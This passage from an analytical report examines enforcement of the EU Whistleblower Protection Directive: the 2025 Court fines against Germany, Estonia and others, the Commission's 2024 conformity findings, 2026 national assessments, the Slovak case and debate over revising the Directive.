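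The Court then set the lump sum at €34 million without giving a calculation or a coefficient of its own. This was about €2.9 million, or 8%, below the Commission's request, and slightly less than it had wanted for the first period alone. Removing population from the formula is unlikely to explain the reduction, because Germany's income per head is above the EU average and an "n" factor based only on GDP would have been higher. The unsupported coefficient of 10 is a more likely reason, but this is not certain from the judgment.

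### The fines of March 2025 and Estonia's daily penalty

The Court of Justice of the European Union fined Germany and the four other remaining states on 6 March 2025. Its *Failure to fulfil obligations* (2025) lists the five fines, shown here with the earlier one against Poland.

| State | Lump sum | Daily penalty after judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €34,000,000 | None |
| Poland | €7,000,000 | €40,000 if the breach continued |
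| Czech Republic | €2,300,000 | None |
| Hungary | €1,750,000 | None |
| Estonia | €500,000 | €1,500 if the breach continued |
| Luxembourg | €375,000 | None |

The lump sums total €45,925,000, of which Germany owed almost three quarters. Much of the difference between countries is due to their capacity to pay. For infringements of the same seriousness, the daily amount under the Commission's formula was more than 100 times higher for Germany than for Estonia.

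The Court accepted slightly more of Estonia's case than of Germany's. Estonia's employment and civil service laws already banned retaliation against whistleblowers, and it had further protections in areas such as corruption and money laundering. The Commission wanted the Court to ignore these laws because Estonia had never notified them. The Court refused, since a law can protect people even if the Commission has not been notified of it. It found no proof that the harm was as great as it would have been without any protection, but it still called the failure particularly serious. Estonia's argument that it had never before faced a case of this kind made no difference.

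Estonia had asked the Court to halve the Commission's proposed daily rates, from €600 to €300 for the lump sum and from €2,340 to €1,170 for the penalty payment. The Court set the penalty payment at €1,500 a day, between the two proposals. It imposed a lump sum of €500,000, whereas the Commission's rate of €600 a day would have produced about €705,000 over the whole period up to the judgment.

The Court imposed a penalty payment even though Estonia's law had been in force for about six months when it ruled. It held no hearing, so it assessed the situation as of 14 August 2023, when the written procedure closed and Estonia still had no law. The Court recognised that this might have changed and made the €1,500 payable only if the breach still existed on the day of the judgment.

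Some accounts do not reflect that condition. *ECJ Ordered Several Member States to Financial Penalties* (Wahl, 2025) states that Estonia must pay the daily sum because its failure had persisted. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor describes the penalty as "continuing", although the same entry reports that Estonia's law took effect in September 2024.

Estonia probably never owed the penalty, but no public document seems to confirm this. Estonia's law does not prove it, because the country also had to transpose the whole Directive and notify the Commission. In the German case, the Commission told the Court when it considered transposition complete, but the Estonian judgment mentions no such message. The Court even said that the breach had lasted three years, although only 20 months had passed between the transposition deadline and August 2023.

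### Eurocadres and the Monitor during the court cases

Eurocadres does not appear to have commented publicly on the letters, referrals or fines. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor, which Eurocadres had helped to launch, reported on the cases as they went through the Court, but the comment it published on the Polish judgment came from Kozak-Maśnicka.

There is also no sign that the Commission or the Court relied on the Monitor. The German and Estonian judgments do not cite it. The Commission's stated sources for its 2024 report are the laws that governments had notified and outside research that its justice department had commissioned. The Commission does not list the material behind that research, so the research may have used the Monitor. The Commission had little need of outside monitoring for the late-transposition cases, because it could check its own records of what governments had notified.

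## From missing laws to defective laws, 2024 to 2026

When Poland passed its act in June 2024, all 27 member states had a whistleblower law, and attention turned to whether those laws conformed to the Directive. Conformity is harder to check than lateness, because the Commission has to compare each law with the Directive provision by provision. Punishing defects also takes longer, since a fine for them requires a second judgment.

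### The Commission's findings of July 2024

The Commission published its eleven-page comparison on 3 July 2024. It covered the 24 states that had declared complete transposition by 17 December 2023, leaving out Belgium, Estonia and Poland. The Commission examined only the text of the laws, because it considered that they had applied for too short a time, and that it had too little information, to assess how they worked in practice. The report attributed most defects to "several", "most" or "roughly half" of the states without naming them, so workers cannot learn from it whether their own country's law is sound.

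Several states had narrowed the range of breaches that people can report. Some left out acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it, which excludes certain reports about corporate tax. Others did not cover reasonable suspicions or attempts to conceal a breach. About half of the states had problems with their rules on national security. Some excluded all classified information, and a few excluded whole groups such as military or intelligence staff.

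Several states also failed to cover EU acts that had been added to the Directive's annex, which lists the laws whose breaches people can report. The same gap could affect reports about artificial intelligence. Article 87 of the EU AI Act of 2024 applies the Directive to reports of breaches of that act and to the people who make them. Under the act as adopted, Article 87 applies from 2 August 2026, the act's general date of application. But a national whistleblower law with a fixed list of EU acts may not mention the AI Act, which would leave a worker unsure whether the law protects her.

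The Parliament kept the obligation to report internally first out of the Directive in 2019, but several member states included it in their national laws. These states either required an internal report first or allowed people to go straight to an authority only in specific circumstances.

A few states let corporate groups run a single reporting channel for all their companies. The Directive allows firms with 50 to 249 workers to share resources for receiving and investigating reports, but every larger company needs its own channel. The Commission objected to group-level channels because it wants reporting channels to be close and accessible to the people who might use them.

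Several states had loosened the conditions for revealing a whistleblower's identity without consent. Some allowed it outside investigations and court proceedings, and some omitted safeguards such as warning the whistleblower beforehand. Most states had also narrowed the protection from lawsuits over issues such as defamation, data protection or trade secrets, for instance by excluding public disclosures or people who helped with a report.

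Several states had weakened the rule on the burden of proof. Some required the worker to prove that the report was lawful, or to produce initial evidence that the employer had retaliated. In one state, the employer bears the burden for only two years.

### How the findings compare with Eurocadres' requests

Eurocadres had made six requests to governments in 2021. Some concerned duties the Directive already imposed, and others went beyond what it required.

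| Eurocadres' request | Does the Directive require it? | The Commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cover breaches of national law | No | A large majority of states went beyond the Directive's scope, but only a few added areas such as labour law or safety at work |
| Secure union rights | No | No finding on unions, but some states do not properly protect people who help a whistleblower |
| Protect reports to a line manager or human resources | Unclear | No finding |
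| Protect whistleblowers who copy documents | Yes, unless the copying is a "self-standing" crime | About half of the states transposed this incorrectly |
| Define reasonable belief | No, but a whistleblower's motives must not matter | A few states appear to take motives into account |
| Make employers prove that a measure had nothing to do with the report | Yes, as the Commission reads the Directive | Several states transposed this incorrectly |

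The finding on documents supports Eurocadres' warning about prosecutions for copying evidence. According to the Commission, a crime is self-standing only if it is unrelated to the report or was not necessary to reveal the breach. Most of the states that got this wrong had left out the term "self-standing", so whistleblowers could still lose their protection for an offence they had to commit to expose wrongdoing.

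The Commission can take a state to Court over defects like this one, but not simply because its law gives unions no role or excludes working conditions, since such a law may still conform to the Directive.

### The assessments of 2026

By 2026 there was more evidence about how the laws worked. Transparency International had reviewed 20 countries in late 2023 and found that 19 fell short in at least one of four areas: direct reporting to authorities, remedies, free advice and penalties. On 21 April 2026 it published a study of the whole EU with its Irish chapter and WIN. *How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026) drew on contributions from 19 national experts, court cases, the work of national authorities and monitoring by campaign groups.

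Nowers, who also contributed, summarises the findings. Courts and authorities rarely order employers to reinstate whistleblowers, and compensation is often slow or capped. Penalties range from €15 to €1 million, but authorities seldom impose them and usually set them near the bottom of that range. Authorities handle few formally recognised whistleblowing reports, which suggests that many people do not know about the laws or that officials interpret them narrowly.

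*Raising the Floor*, which Government Accountability Project prepared with WIN, scores the national laws in force on 31 December 2025 against 20 standards drawn from the Directive, human rights case law and other international norms. A state received one point for substantially meeting a standard, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing for failing. A second expert checked each assessment.

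The average was 14.2 out of 20. Cyprus and Romania came first with 18. Germany came last with 10, although it had told the Court that its law was late partly because it wanted to go further than the Directive. According to the report, Germany scored low mainly because of its rules on the burden of proof and on remedies. In an earlier study by the same organisation and the International Bar Association, the 13 EU states that had comprehensive laws in 2018 scored between 1 and 16. The Directive therefore seems to have raised the minimum considerably.

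The laws were strongest on who is protected and weakest on reports that people make as part of their normal duties. They were also weak on what happens when a whistleblower goes to court.

| Protection | Share of available points |
|---|---|
| Range of people protected | 94.4% |
| Ban on retaliation | 90.7% |
| Ban on gag orders | 88.9% |
| Temporary relief during a court case | 55.6% |
| Full compensation | 50.0% |
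| Burden of proof on the employer | 40.7% |
| Restoration of job or professional status | 35.2% |
| Reports made as part of a person's normal duties | 14.8% |

The lowest result is close to Eurocadres' complaint about line managers. In most states, someone who raises a problem in the course of their work is protected only if they use the prescribed channel, but most people raise problems outside it.

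The result for the burden of proof needs more caution. Fourteen states scored zero, whereas the Commission had found fault with "several" in 2024. The Government Accountability Project reads the Directive as strictly as the Commission does, so it marks down laws that let employers win by citing "justified reasons". A government could therefore have lost points even if it had copied the binding article, which uses the looser phrase "duly justified grounds".

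These two studies are not independent of each other. WIN co-published one and helped to prepare the other, and Nowers notes that they used many of the same national experts. A high score for a law also does not show that the law works. A third project, VoiceGuard, interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals such as lawyers, judges and psychologists in six countries. It reported systemic failures in Romania, even though Romania tied for first place in the ranking. Whistleblowers described internal channels where reports disappeared and employers who tried to discredit them before looking into the problem. Luxembourg did much better. 80% of respondents there were satisfied that their report had been handled professionally, but the project interviewed so few whistleblowers that this figure may represent only a handful of people.

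The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, workers and other civil society groups, took evidence from a wider range of organisations. The Commission was evaluating the Directive and had invited the EESC to contribute. According to the EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, its study group consulted 84 organisations, 67 of them through in-person or virtual visits to Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania in February and March 2026. Forty organisations completed a questionnaire, including 13 public authorities, seven workers' organisations and four business or employer organisations. Twelve of the 40 were Danish and only four Romanian, so the sample is not balanced even across those five countries.

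The EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, adopted in June, describes the national laws as an important step forward but finds major gaps in practice, including long procedures and persistent fear of retaliation. Many of those consulted thought the Directive's scope was too narrow, particularly on social and workplace matters. Some also argued that involving unions can make reporting channels more independent and credible, as Eurocadres had in 2021.

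### Has the Commission enforced conformity?

In *Conformity Check* (2024), Nowers expected the Commission to open infringement procedures over defective laws where necessary. Nearly two years later, EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) stated that no enforcement action on "substantive compliance failures" had yet followed, but it also credited EU enforcement and a court ruling for a change of course in Slovakia.

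The Slovak government wanted to replace the Whistleblower Protection Office with a new authority that would also handle compensation for victims of crime. TASR's *EC Launches Infringement against Slovakia over Whistleblower Protection* reported critics' objections that this would cut short the term of the office's elected head and change how whistleblowers obtain and keep protection. On 28 November 2025, before parliament voted, the European Chief Prosecutor wrote to the Commission about the plan under the rules that protect the EU budget, according to EPPO's *Statement regarding the legislative amendments proposed by the Slovak government* (2025).

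Slovakia's parliament passed the law in December and overrode President Peter Pellegrini's veto. The Constitutional Court suspended the law before it took effect. The Commission opened an infringement procedure in January 2026, and talks on a payment to Slovakia from the EU's recovery fund stopped, according to TASR's *EC* (2026). Parliament repealed the law on 17 March, as Whistleblowing International Network's *Slovakia U-Turns as EU Enforcement and Civil Society Prevail* (2026) recorded. The Commission closed the case on 8 July.

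The European Commission's *July infringements package* (2026) attributes the repeal to the Commission's "swift intervention" and its dialogue with the Slovak authorities. The Commission's letter probably helped, but the government also faced a suspended law and a delayed payment, and the sequence of events does not show which pressure mattered most.

The EU Whistleblowing Monitor's statement was therefore too broad, because the Slovak case was about an authority's independence and the risk of retaliation, not late notification. However, the case concerned a new threat to an existing system rather than one of the defects the Commission had described in 2024. The statement appears to have been right about those older defects when the site published it.

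It is less clear whether that was still true in December 2026. Neither the July package nor the package of 19 November, as reproduced in EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026), announced any other case under the Directive. However, the Commission's packages present only "key decisions" and refer readers to a register for the rest.

One of the original cases over late transposition, against Belgium, was also still open in April 2026. Belgium had notified further provisions in 2024, and the Commission was still assessing whether its transposition was complete. A person facing court proceedings after blowing the whistle had asked for the Commission's reasoned opinion to Belgium, arguing that the Belgian authorities were wrong to claim full transposition. The Commission refused in order to protect its investigation. The European Ombudsman upheld the refusal in the *Decision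 on the European Commission's refusal to grant public access*, and noted that the reasoned opinion contained only general information about Belgium's plans in 2022.

Governments have also corrected laws without a public conformity case. Nowers lists Bulgaria, Greece, Ireland, Latvia and Romania as having amended theirs, and attributes several changes to Commission feedback or to conditions on EU recovery money. Campaigners have filed formal complaints to add pressure, including one against Germany by the German group Whistleblower-Netzwerk.

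### Whether to reopen the Directive

The Directive requires the Commission to evaluate how it works. The Commission began consulting in August 2025, according to EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Evaluation of Whistleblowing Directive Now Underway*, and ran a public questionnaire from 28 January to 22 April 2026. Nowers expected the final report by the end of 2026. On 27 November, national experts met in Brussels to discuss the preliminary findings of a study the Commission is using for the evaluation, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev* by Slovenia's anti-corruption authority, the Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije. The Commission does not appear to have published its conclusions by early December.

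The evaluation could lead to a proposal to amend the Directive, which Transparency International opposes. In *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers*, it says the main weaknesses are in national laws and their application, and warns that reopening the Directive could undermine existing protections. Nowers and Terracol (2026), in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, also warn that while the EU is trying to reduce administrative burdens, governments that accepted the Directive in 2019 might use a revision to weaken it. *Raising the Floor* lends some support to leaving the text unchanged, since it finds that many states could improve their scores considerably with one or two reforms to national law.

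Some of the changes that others want would be hard to make across the EU without amending the Directive. Few states, for example, have chosen to cover working conditions. The EESC asked in 2018 for a legal basis in the treaty article on workers' rights, and many of those it consulted in 2026 still wanted broader coverage. The European Broadcasting Union has called for better protection for people who go public. The Directive sets the conditions for that protection, so a stronger EU-wide guarantee would probably require new wording.

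Opponents of revising the Directive have a harder case to make on the burden of proof. Rebegea and Terracol found that many national laws repeat the Directive's language without shifting the burden to employers, which suggests that the language is part of the problem. Transparency International and the Government Accountability Project want the Commission to issue guidance on interpreting the Directive. This would avoid a revision, but unlike an amended article, guidance would not bind national courts.

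Eurocadres does not appear to have taken a public position on reopening the Directive. It addressed its 2021 requests to national governments, which could grant all six without a change to EU law. But the EU would have to legislate again to make every state cover working conditions or guarantee union representation.

Only four employers' organisations answered the EESC's survey, so it provides little evidence of employers' views. The EESC found that small firms often lack the money and expertise to run reporting channels. It recommended exploring shared or sector-wide channels "in line with the Directive", which would ease the burden without necessarily changing the Directive's text.

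### The Monitor after transposition

Now that every member state has a law, the EU Whistleblowing Monitor tracks how countries amend and apply those laws. The European Commission has funded more detailed pages on seven pilot countries through a programme called SAFE for Whistleblowers. The page on Slovakia, for example, includes an evaluation of the national law as well as the usual list of dated events. The Commission thus funds a website that publishes criticism of the Commission's enforcement record, although the site carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' alone.

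The rest of the site still depends on volunteers, who now cover fewer countries. In the early days only Denmark lacked a named editor, but the 2026 page also lacks one for Belgium, Hungary, Latvia and Slovenia.

WIN and Transparency International Ireland host the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, as they did in its early days, and are the only partner organisations listed on its 2026 page. Nowers, who has moved from WIN to Transparency International Ireland, leads the project. Eurocadres no longer appears. Its president, Glaise, was on the steering group shown on the site's earlier page, but the 2026 page does not mention a steering group. Transparency International EU, which also had a seat, is missing too, so the change does not seem to have been aimed at Eurocadres in particular.

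There seems to be no public explanation for the change. Eurocadres may have withdrawn, the steering group may have dissolved, or the page may list only the organisations responsible for the EU-funded project. At least one personal link remains, since Jefflén, the former president of Eurocadres, is still the volunteer editor for Sweden.
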